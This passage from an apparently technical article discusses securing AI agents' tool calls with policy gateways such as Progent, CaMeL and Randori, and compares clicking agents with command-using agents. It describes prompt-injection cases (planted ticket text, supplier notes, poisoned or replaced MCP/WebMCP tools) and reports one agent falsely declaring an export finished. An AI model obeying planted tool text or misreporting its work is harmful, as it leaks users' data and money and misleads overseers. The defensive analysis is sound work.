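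3. It looks up order 1042 in the shop's database and gets the agent's current ticket from the ticket system.
4. It evaluates the rule for `refund_order`, using the arguments and the facts it has looked up.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.
6. If it allows the call, it sends the server exactly what it checked, with a token that the agent doesn't have.
7. It logs the call, the facts, the decision and the server's response.

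The separate token matters because an agent with its own token could call the server directly and skip all the checks.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that security and compliance teams write the rules outside the agent's code, in a policy language called Cedar. If no rule permits a call, the gateway refuses it and returns an error to the agent, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. The gateway also hides any tool that the agent could never call. But it applies these rules only to MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer data for an agent to read, and the gateway always allows requests for that data.

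### The refund rule

The shop's rule might look like this in pseudocode:

```
rule for refund_order(order_id, amount_cents, currency):
    ticket = ticket_system.current_ticket(session)
    order  = shop_database.find(order_id)

    refuse if order does not exist
    refuse if order_id is not ticket.order_id
    refuse if order.customer is not ticket.customer
    refuse if currency is not order.currency
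    refuse if amount_cents > order.refundable_cents
    refuse if amount_cents > 5000
    otherwise allow
```

The agent asks to refund 40 euros on order 1042. The gateway allows the call because the order is the one in the ticket, it belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, and the refund is below the 50-euro limit.

Suppose text planted in the customer's message leads the agent to request 400 euros. The gateway would reject the call before checking the rule, because the amount exceeds the schema's 200-euro maximum. A request for 80 euros would pass the schema but fail the rule's 50-euro check.

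Next, a fraudster places twenty small orders, reports every parcel as damaged and asks for 45 euros each time. Every call passes every line of the rule, and the shop pays out 900 euros. To prevent this, the rule needs a running total, which the gateway can keep in its own log:

```
    ask if refunds_today + amount_cents > 30000
```

With this line just before "otherwise allow", the gateway allows the first six refunds, which total 270 euros. The seventh would bring the total to 315, so the gateway holds it and the other thirteen for a person to review. It holds them instead of refusing them because problems at the courier could produce just as many honest claims.

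The gateway has to add each refund to the total before it sends the call. Otherwise, if the total is 225 euros and two calls for 45-euro refunds arrive together, each would appear to bring the total to 270, and both would pass.

AWS's gateway supports rules that span several calls, but it groups them by a session ID that the calling program must supply. If the shop's program started a new session for each ticket, a per-session total would presumably start at zero each time, and all twenty refunds would go through.

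### Rules about the order of calls

The gateway can also use the log to enforce the order of calls. If the owner wants the agent to open the photo of the damage before issuing a refund, the gateway can refuse `refund_order` until the log contains a call to `get_photo` for the same ticket.

A rule that requires a later action, such as emailing the customer after every refund, is harder to enforce because the gateway can block calls but can't make the agent send the email. It could, however, block the agent from closing the ticket until the email has gone out.

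### Rules about where data may go

Other rules concern the flow of data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a check must use the file's history to detect the problem.

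Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this history. When the agent creates a file, the file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to create it. In their tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Tracking is harder when a language model has read the data, because anything it writes afterwards might depend on anything it has read. If the gateway treated all of that output as suspect, an agent could hardly do anything after opening one customer's message.

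Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A reading model handles untrusted text and returns values, but can't call tools. For the shop, the program might be:

```
ticket = get_ticket(5531)
amount = ask_reader("What refund is requested, in cents?", ticket.text)
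refund_order(ticket.order_id, amount, "EUR")
```

Text planted in the ticket could change `amount`, but it couldn't add a call that emails the customer list to a stranger, because the planning model finishes the program before the reading model opens the ticket.

An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before a tool call, it runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that checks the arguments and their labels. One policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. Requiring the same of refund amounts would block every amount a customer asked for, so the shop would do better to accept amounts from tickets and rely on the 50-euro limit.

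CaMeL's program exists before any tool runs, so another program can check it in advance. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, does this with temporal logic, which can express rules about what must happen before or after something else. The shop's email rule would be:

```
AG( refund_order → AF send_email )
```

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker reports that path and the planning model tries again.

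Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for a team that responds to computer break-ins, with one unsafe plan for each rule. In one plan, the agent cut a computer off from the network without the required approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

### Progent

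*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the shop's gateway because it leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and refuses any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the rules for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list says to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow this. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to forward it, but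 no rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

Planted text could also cause the model to add a rule that allows the attack. Progent therefore checks each rule change with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Progent accepts a change automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the current rules block. Any other change needs approval.

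Progent depends on typed calls. Shi and colleagues suggest that a later version could restrict clicks to certain regions of the screen, but such rules would have the same weakness as the coordinate rules for the refund button.

### How well the rules stop prompt injection

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. It plants an attacker's instructions in the tools' output and measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

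With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The initial rules, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the rate to 2.5% on their own. Only 6% of the later changes needed approval. The test automatically approved every request for more permissions, but when a person reviewed the rules and the changes that needed approval, no attacks succeeded.

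These are good results, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and some newer models resist them without help. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. They also tried attacks that adapt to the defence. With GPT-4o-mini, 52.4% of these succeeded against an undefended agent and 7.7% against one with Progent.

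AgentDojo's own attack succeeded most often when a request left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, it succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests and at most 63.9% of the time on requests that named the action. This favours giving agents narrow jobs, such as processing refunds.

Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced task completion by up to 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which concerns attacks that spread from one agent to another, calls CaMeL's reduction comparatively modest. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and found a much larger drop, from 66.7% of tasks completed to 37.5%, when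 they turned on its policies.

The policies also had few attacks left to stop. With the policies off, only 1 of 240 attacks succeeded, because the separation between the two models stopped the rest. In about two thirds of the test's combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. The policies may be more useful against stronger attacks, but on this evidence they add little protection relative to their drawbacks.

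Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks data. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the value count as trusted. Their own agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter whose tracking they proved correct with the proof checker Lean. Randori also lets the planning model accept certain untrusted data before the agent has read any.

Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and 2 of 432 attacks succeeded. In both attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about data sources can stop such attacks only by refusing every payment based on a file.

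Li, Wen and colleagues designed the harder benchmark in *AgentDyn* (2026) because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 of their tasks do, and each also includes helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so a defence can't simply make the agent ignore everything it reads.

| Benchmark and model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
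|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| | Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| | Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The task-completion figures for banking come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL without policies could be chance. The AgentDyn results are much clearer. CaMeL failed every task on all four main models because its program can't include steps the agent discovers only later. Progent's best result was 25%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was less than half the undefended agent's score.

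### Who writes the rules

Progent's failures on AgentDyn came largely from having a model write new rules for each task. The model had to choose among 27 to 39 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly all the useful tools. The refund agent does the same kind of job for every ticket, so the owner can write its rules once by hand. This takes time, and someone has to update the rules when the tools or the shop's policy change. But on a second benchmark, handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for Progent's generated rules.

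Generated rules also vary from one attempt to the next. Gong and colleagues, whose CSAgent relies on rules that developers prepare in advance, had a model write rules for the same functions several times at its least random setting. The average similarity was 0.76 overall and 0.60 for the meaning of the rules alone, where 1 means identical.

AWS lets people write a rule in ordinary English, which software then translates into Cedar. Someone still has to check the translation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its Cedar rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. Testing the rule with a $750 refund, as in another AWS example, wouldn't reveal the mistake.

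Progent can also combine fixed rules with generated ones. The fixed rules take precedence, so the owner could write the 50-euro limit by hand and let a model add tighter rules for each ticket. The fixed rule should forbid refunds above 50 euros rather than allow smaller ones, because the model couldn't tighten a fixed rule that allowed refunds.

### What a human approver sees

When the gateway holds the fraudster's seventh refund, it could show the owner this:

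```
Refund        45.00 EUR to the original payment method
Order         1187, paid 45.00 EUR
Reason held   Today's refunds would reach 315.00 EUR (limit 300.00)
Earlier today 6 refunds, all to the same delivery address
```

The gateway fills in these lines from the call and from its own lookups, so planted text can't make the agent misdescribe the refund. If the owner approves, the gateway sends exactly this call.

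A screenshot of the order page might give the owner useful context, such as the customer's message, but it wouldn't show the six earlier refunds. The owner would also be approving a click instead of this exact call.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such details help. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions with one of four displays.

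| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Typed arguments appear to help, but people who saw them still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. This may be because many of the violations, like the invoice file, were visible only in earlier steps. The display that showed the consequence did best, though its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. For the invoice, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor.

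None of the four displays was a screenshot, so the study doesn't show how much better a typed request is than one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked a computer-use agent's work from a list of its steps with summaries, and they missed small errors that had large effects. An approver will probably do better when shown one refund and the reason it was held than when shown a long record of clicks.

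### Permitted calls that nobody wanted

A call can pass every rule and still be a mistake. If the customer's parcel arrived intact and the photo shows someone else's broken cup, the gateway will still allow the 40-euro refund, because a rule about amounts can't detect a false claim. The owner can limit such losses by capping total refunds and reviewing a sample of them. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent a similar problem, in which an attacker persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several that the user would accept.

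The gateway can also apply a correct rule to incorrect facts. In many shops, customers type the order number into a web form, so the number in the ticket may be wrong or belong to someone else. The shop's rule therefore checks that the order and the ticket belong to the same customer. This check is only as reliable as the way the ticket system identifies customers.

Facts can also go out of date. Suppose the gateway looks up how much of an order can still be refunded, then holds the refund overnight. If an employee refunds the whole order by hand in the meantime, the refundable amount is zero by morning. Zhu and Wang propose rechecking everything against the system that holds the official record immediately before the action takes effect. For refunds, the shop's server should do this in the same step as the payment, so that nothing can change in between.

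Zhu and Wang also count an action as complete only when that system returns a matching receipt, not when the agent reports success. A missing receipt doesn't prove failure, so if none arrives, the gateway should keep the 40 euros in the day's total until it can find out whether the server paid. A matching receipt confirms the refund, provided that `refund_order` does what it declares.

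## Verifying that an operation does what it declares

The owner wrote `refund_order` and can read its code, but the courier's tools are harder to trust. Suppose the courier's MCP server offers `track_parcel`, with the description "Look up where a parcel is". The gateway can check that the tracking number belongs to order 1042, but the courier's code might also sign the customer up for marketing messages. The description might be accurate when the owner approves the tool in March and wrong by June. If the agent uses the courier's website through WebMCP, an advertiser's script on the same page could replace `track_parcel` with a different tool.

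### Code that does more than its description

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no step that compares a tool's description with its code. The MCP overview advises developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, since calling a tool runs whatever its author wrote.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python and had a language model compare each description with the code. The model flagged 9.9% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description at all. These are some of the mismatches:

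| What the description says | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to a trading exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Converts a local PDF file | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any query and saves the changes |
| Repeats a message | Repeats the message and adds a secret key |

The most common mismatch, at 35% of the total, was a description of features that the code lacked. This often only wastes the agent's time, but it is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard, as with the trading exchange. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the mismatches.

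People checked 400 of the model's verdicts. Of the 200 tools it had flagged, 192 had real mismatches, as did 5 of the 200 it had passed. The model passed about 15,000 tools, so it probably missed a few hundred mismatches, which would put the true rate closer to 12%.

Ordinary security scanners missed most of the 197 confirmed mismatches. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50, and Semgrep, which looks for insecure code, flagged 5. Code that uploads a PDF may be free of bugs and still contradict a description that says the conversion is local. A scanner that examines only the code can't detect that contradiction.

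*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with the documentation in their repositories and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. One server's documentation described read-only access to GitHub, but its code included a function that modifies user information. Another server's documentation omitted the functions that place and cancel stock orders. That server's tool list might still have included `submit_order`, so the 13% isn't a count of false tool descriptions.

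Most of these mismatches are probably accidents, such as when a developer changes the code but forgets to update the description. A deliberate version is tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a tool's description. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers for obvious cases and found none, but it used fixed patterns that could have missed disguised instructions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025), an earlier and larger survey, found 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions.

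A tool's name can also mislead without being false. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) describes a shopping site with a tool named `finalizeCart`. The user wants to view the final cart, but the tool might complete the purchase. Huang leaves open whether the site or the agent would be to blame.

### Tools that change after approval

Kraishan also found that, of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were new descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a company changing its hosting from an attacker taking over the server.

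The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the owner can't use it to find out when the courier rewrote `track_parcel`. MCP has a notification for changes to a tool list. According to Model Context Protocol, servers that support the notification should send it to subscribed clients. A hostile server could withhold it, and it doesn't cover a change to the code behind an unchanged description.

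The agent's host may not detect the change either. Li and Gao tested four popular host applications and found that they ran whichever tool the model selected without independently checking the choice. They would even try to call a tool no longer on the list if the model selected it from earlier in the conversation.

### What a read-only label is worth

Hints such as `readOnlyHint` don't verify what a tool does, because the tool's author sets them. While MCP's hints were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients in practice treat installing a server as a sign of trust. The protocol's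 maintainers acknowledge that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files.

The WebKit team objected that WebMCP has the same weakness. WebMCP's own security document, which Jones (2025) quoted on a W3C mailing list, acknowledges it. According to W3C minutes, the community group was still discussing in May 2026 whether to move that document into the specification.

Google's advice to agent developers is more permissive than MCP's rule. Chrome for Developers recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. An agent that followed this advice on the packaging supplier's site would let the supplier decide whether the agent asks before acting.

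### Planted tools on a web page

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what happens when an attacker changes a page's tool list. They assumed that the attacker controlled a third-party script on the site, such as an advertising script. Because WebMCP lets scripts register tools while the page is open, the attacker's script could replace a real tool with one of the same name, or add a new tool and describe it as a normal part of the task.

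The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their four tasks were saving a research article, emailing a sales report, checking out a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the planted tool, which then sent data from the task to the attacker.

| Attack | Average success | Tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a real tool | 94% to 100% | 17% to 18% |
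| Adding a tool with a misleading description | 36% to 61% | 81% to 85% |

Replacing a tool usually broke the task, partly because of how the researchers built the replacements, so a user would probably notice. The added tools were harder to notice because the agent usually still finished the job.

A more capable model may resist a misleading description. One such attack succeeded an average of 74% of the time against two older models and 59% against three newer ones. But if an attacker replaces a tool before the agent has used it, even a very capable model may have no reason to be suspicious, because the replacement has the expected name.

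Lee and colleagues also varied individual parts of a planted tool's definition. The agents never called the tool when its name and description were neutral. When it was labelled read-only and the description stayed neutral, they called it in 87% of runs on average.

The label probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the second tool also had a different name, one that sounded like a routine business step. Lee and colleagues found elsewhere that a plausible name could produce a 39% success rate. The 87% also comes from a single scenario. When they tested a read-only label across all four tasks, the average was only 6%. The label can make a planted tool more attractive in some settings, but 87% is a poor estimate of its usual effect. The tests also used a script that imitates WebMCP, and Chrome's version may behave differently.

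### Binding a tool to its origin

Lee and colleagues tried two defences. For replaced tools, they recorded the origin of each registration (roughly, the site it came from) and rejected a second tool with the same name from a different origin. For added tools, they limited which arguments a tool from another company could receive. Successful attacks fell to zero. The agents still called the planted tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. This is encouraging for anyone building a gateway, because the customer's data can stay in the shop even when the agent is fooled.

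However, the researchers simulated the origin check in software between the agent and the page. In a real browser, an advertiser's script included directly in the courier's page would share the courier's origin, so the browser would have to record which script registered each tool. On the shop's own admin page, the owner can more simply load no outside scripts.

MCP servers need a similar check. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or to prove that nobody has altered their contents, and it recommends digital signatures. A signature would help the owner confirm that the courier published `track_parcel`, but not that the courier's description of it is accurate.

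### Pinning the approved version

When the owner approves a tool, the gateway can save a fingerprint of its definition, which is a short code computed from the name, description, schemas and hints:

```
server        mcp.courier.example
tool          track_parcel
fingerprint   9f2c71e0...
approved      3 March
```

If the courier later adds an optional field for the customer's phone number, the fingerprint changes and the gateway blocks the tool until someone reviews it. Saving the server's address also lets the gateway detect a move to another host.

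For a server that runs on the shop's own computer, the owner can also pin the program, so that its code stays the same until the owner updates it. The courier's server runs on the courier's computers, so the owner can pin only the definition, and the server's behaviour can still change. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to 16 servers over more than two months. From day 22 onwards, seven tools consistently behaved differently from the first test, although every server reported the same version number as before.

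Pinning also creates work. Kraishan found that at least half of the registry servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published. An owner who has to review new wording every week may start approving it without reading it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, concludes that it isn't safe to check only the servers that have changed before. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and rechecking everything at regular intervals.

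### Testing what the operation changes

The owner can test `refund_order` on a copy of the shop's system. The test first records the order, the payments, the customer's details and the outgoing mail. It then refunds 40 euros and compares everything with the earlier record. The order's refunded total should have risen by 40 euros, with one matching payment and no other unexplained changes. For a read-only tool, the comparison should find no changes. It would catch the example Li and colleagues give of a tool that looks up a user's profile but also updates the time of last access.

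A test can detect only changes in the places it examines. If the tool also sends the customer's address to another company, the shop's database won't show it, so the owner needs to monitor network traffic too. The tool can also pass a test and then behave differently with a larger amount or on a later date. Reading the code can uncover such conditions, but if the tool runs on a remote server, the owner can't be sure that the server runs the published code.

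Testing other companies' tools is harder. A courier, for example, may not provide a test system, and testing a booking tool on the live one would book a real delivery. Repeated tests also raise false alarms. In the *ProbeID* experiment, one tool that listed the folders it could access gave a different answer because the researchers' computer had changed.

### Limiting what the tool can do

The owner can also restrict a tool so that a false description does less harm. If the PDF converter is supposed to work locally, the owner can run it without network access. The hidden upload then fails, and the error may reveal the mismatch. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or sandboxing rather than hints for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

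The owner can't sandbox the courier's server but can limit what the agent sends it. `track_parcel` needs a tracking number, not the customer's name or the contents of the order. Huang describes a clothing site whose search tool asks for the shopper's age, location and pregnancy status, as well as a size and price. The tool might do exactly what its description says and still collect far too much. Because each detail is a separate argument, a gateway can remove the personal ones that are optional and block the call if any are required.

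Limits can't prevent misuse of a permission that the tool needs. `refund_order`, for example, must be able to send money. The payment company may let the owner cap daily refunds and restrict them to the original payment method, but a faulty tool could still refund the wrong order within those limits.

### Receipts from the system that performs the effect

The matching receipt that the gateway waits for shouldn't come only from the server that runs `refund_order`. A receipt from the payment company is stronger evidence because that company moves the money. The gateway could use its own read-only access to look up order 1042 there and confirm that one refund of 40 euros went to the original card. This check would catch a server that refunded 400 euros but reported 40.

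A payment receipt arrives only after the money has moved, so checking receipts mainly limits repeated losses. If a receipt doesn't match the declared operation, the gateway can suspend the tool before it is used again. The payment company's receipt also can't show whether the server emailed the customer list to somebody, and many systems offer no independent record to check.

Lee and colleagues propose a log of every tool registration, change and call, though they didn't build one. Such a log, combined with receipts, would help the owner work out which version of a tool caused a bad refund.

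### Buttons can mislead too

These problems aren't specific to declared operations. A dishonest site can label its payment button "Close", and agents that work from screenshots fall for deceptive pop-ups. Replacing clicks with declared operations doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from misdescribing what an action does.

But false tool descriptions have some dangers that false button labels mostly lack. Shi and colleagues, who counted the mismatches in MCP servers, argue that people can use experience and context to compensate for a poor description, while an agent treats it as a specification for what to do next. A host also typically gives the model the descriptions of all connected tools, so a poisoned description can influence how the agent uses other tools even if it never calls the poisoned one. The host may also skip confirmation for any tool labeled read-only, in which case one false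 label removes the check from every call to that tool. False descriptions are also harder to notice because few people ever read them, whereas customers would soon complain about a "Close" button that charged their cards.

A machine-readable declaration is much easier to check than a button label. The gateway can fingerprint the declaration, compare it with the approved version and detect a new field before the agent uses it. A tester can also work out from the definition of `refund_order` what should and shouldn't happen to order 1042, whereas the label "Continue" gives the tester very little to compare with the result.

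## Measuring task success, cost and coverage against clicking

A gateway and a well-tested `refund_order` won't help the owner much if an agent that can't click finishes only half its tickets. Several research groups have compared agents that click with agents that call commands or tools, and their results seem to conflict. The clicking agents did better in some tests, the agents using commands or tools did better in others, and the two were nearly equal in one. Much of the conflict comes from what each group counted as a command and how it chose its tasks.

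### What a fair comparison keeps the same

A fair comparison uses the same tasks, starting files and final check for both agents. If a clicking agent passes 60% of one benchmark and an API agent passes 70% of another, the gap could come from the models, the tasks or the marking, so we can learn almost nothing about clicking from it.

The final check has to work for both interfaces. If it requires an open dialog, an agent that never opens dialogs will fail even when it has completed the task. Wu and colleagues define each task by the file that the agent saves and use a script to inspect that file.

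Scripts also tend to judge task success more accurately than AI models do. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and people judged 120 completed runs. Scripts that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while an AI model that used the agent's record and screenshots matched it on 95. A screenshot can look right even if, for example, the agent has typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Scripts need testing too, since 450 trial runs turned up 76 cases in which the error was in the script.

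Both agents also need the same instructions. *ASIL* (2026) compares clicks with structured actions on 380 tasks and uses the same final check for both. But in its main comparison, only the agent with structured actions received hints derived from that check. *ASIL* acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

### 440 tasks in 18 applications

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. Zhou and colleagues started with OpenComputer's tasks, which cover programs such as LibreOffice, the audio editor Audacity and the design program FreeCAD. The original instructions often listed the menus to open, so they rewrote them to describe only the desired result. They dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface and added others for balance. An agent passed a task only if the final state met every check.

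The clicking agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The other agents used text commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages desktop applications for agents. These commands have names and documented options, so they are a reasonable stand-in for declared operations. The agents could read files, but their prompt told them not to edit files directly or write scripts that did so. Without that rule, the test would largely have measured how well the models program.

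The best clicking agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%.

That comparison flatters the commands, because GPT-5.5 is the newer model and Zhou and colleagues didn't test it with clicks. Three models tried both interfaces, and the gap was much wider:

| Model | Passed by clicking | Passed with commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
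| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

Results also varied more across kinds of work with commands than with clicks. GPT-5.5 with commands passed every task in the game engine Godot but under 10% in RenderDoc, a tool for debugging graphics. GPT-5.4 with clicks passed between 43% and 88% of tasks in every category. An application's own interface usually offers some way to do each job, whereas an agent using commands can do only what somebody has written a command for.

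Two tasks show how each approach can outperform the other. The first was to create a four-page diagram in draw.io with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command agents created these objects directly, while the clicking agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The second was to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project. The clicking agents used the program's label feature, which is easy to find, but the command agents failed because their commands didn't reliably save labels to the project file.

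### Why the agents failed

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs by the best agent of each kind. With commands, 75 of the 80 failures came mainly from operations that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one, an agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file, but the command crashed trying to read the file as its own project format, and the agent reported that it couldn't do the task. In another, no command covered Audacity's preferences, so the agent guessed which setting controlled the default sample format and guessed wrong.

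At least one failure seems to come from harsh grading. The task was to add a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and the label "Planet". The agent did this, but also set the object's internal name to "Planet", whereas FreeCAD's own menu would have named it "Sphere". The grading script looked for an object named "Sphere", so every check on the object failed. Many users would have been happy with the result. Checks that rely on an interface's default names favour the agent that uses that interface, even when the instructions are the same.

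The clicking agent failed for different reasons. In 49 of its 80 failures, it carried out the steps wrongly or stopped too soon, and in the other 31 it couldn't find the right control. In one run, it made the three labels it was asked for, went through an export dialog and declared the job done, but the exported file didn't exist.

To test whether clicking agents just need better directions, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which menus and buttons to use on 176 tasks. It finished about a fifth faster, but its pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task.

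### Repairing the commands

To find out how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues listed every checkpoint that the scripts could test, such as whether a track has a certain name. They then had GPT-5.5 read the code behind the commands and judge whether any command could reliably produce the result each checkpoint required. It found such a command for only 37.6% of the checkpoints.

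An agent passed 48.2% of the tasks with commands that satisfied 37.6% of the checkpoints. The checkpoint figure measures how complete the commands were and doesn't predict a pass rate. Each checkpoint counts once, however many tasks use it, and partial support counts as none.

GPT-5.5 then repaired or added commands until the commands could satisfy every checkpoint. When Zhou and colleagues ran the tasks again, the pass rate rose to 69.3%, ten percentage points above that of the best clicking agent.

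| Kind of work | Clicking | Original commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
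| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Games | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues call 69.3% an upper bound because whoever made the repairs knew exactly what the scripts would check. A developer without that knowledge would miss some commands that the tasks need and build others that no task uses. The bound applies only to what better coverage could do for this agent, though, and a stronger model might do better with the same commands.

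Even with a command for every checkpoint, the agent failed 135 tasks. The commands could produce the right result, but the agent still had to choose and combine them correctly. Success on web tasks didn't improve. It fell by three tasks in documents and two in spreadsheets, declines small enough that they may be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 when both used the same original commands. Coverage accounts for much of the gap between commands and clicks, but the model's skill with commands clearly matters too.

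### Commands that are really scripts

OpenComputer also compares the two, and commands did much better there. Wei and colleagues removed applications that didn't suit text commands, which left 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of them by clicking and 67.2% with commands. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% by clicking.

So the same Claude model lost about 6 percentage points in OpenComputer when it used commands instead of clicking, and about 24 in the 440-task study. The two studies had different tasks and different rules. In OpenComputer, the command agent could use CLI-Anything and also write its own shell commands and Python scripts, so it could often write a replacement for a missing command.

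That freedom helps the agent but makes the gateway ineffective, because a script the agent has just written is no easier to check than the `run_script` call the owner rejected earlier. The 67.2% therefore comes from an agent that works without a mouse but that a policy can't supervise call by call.

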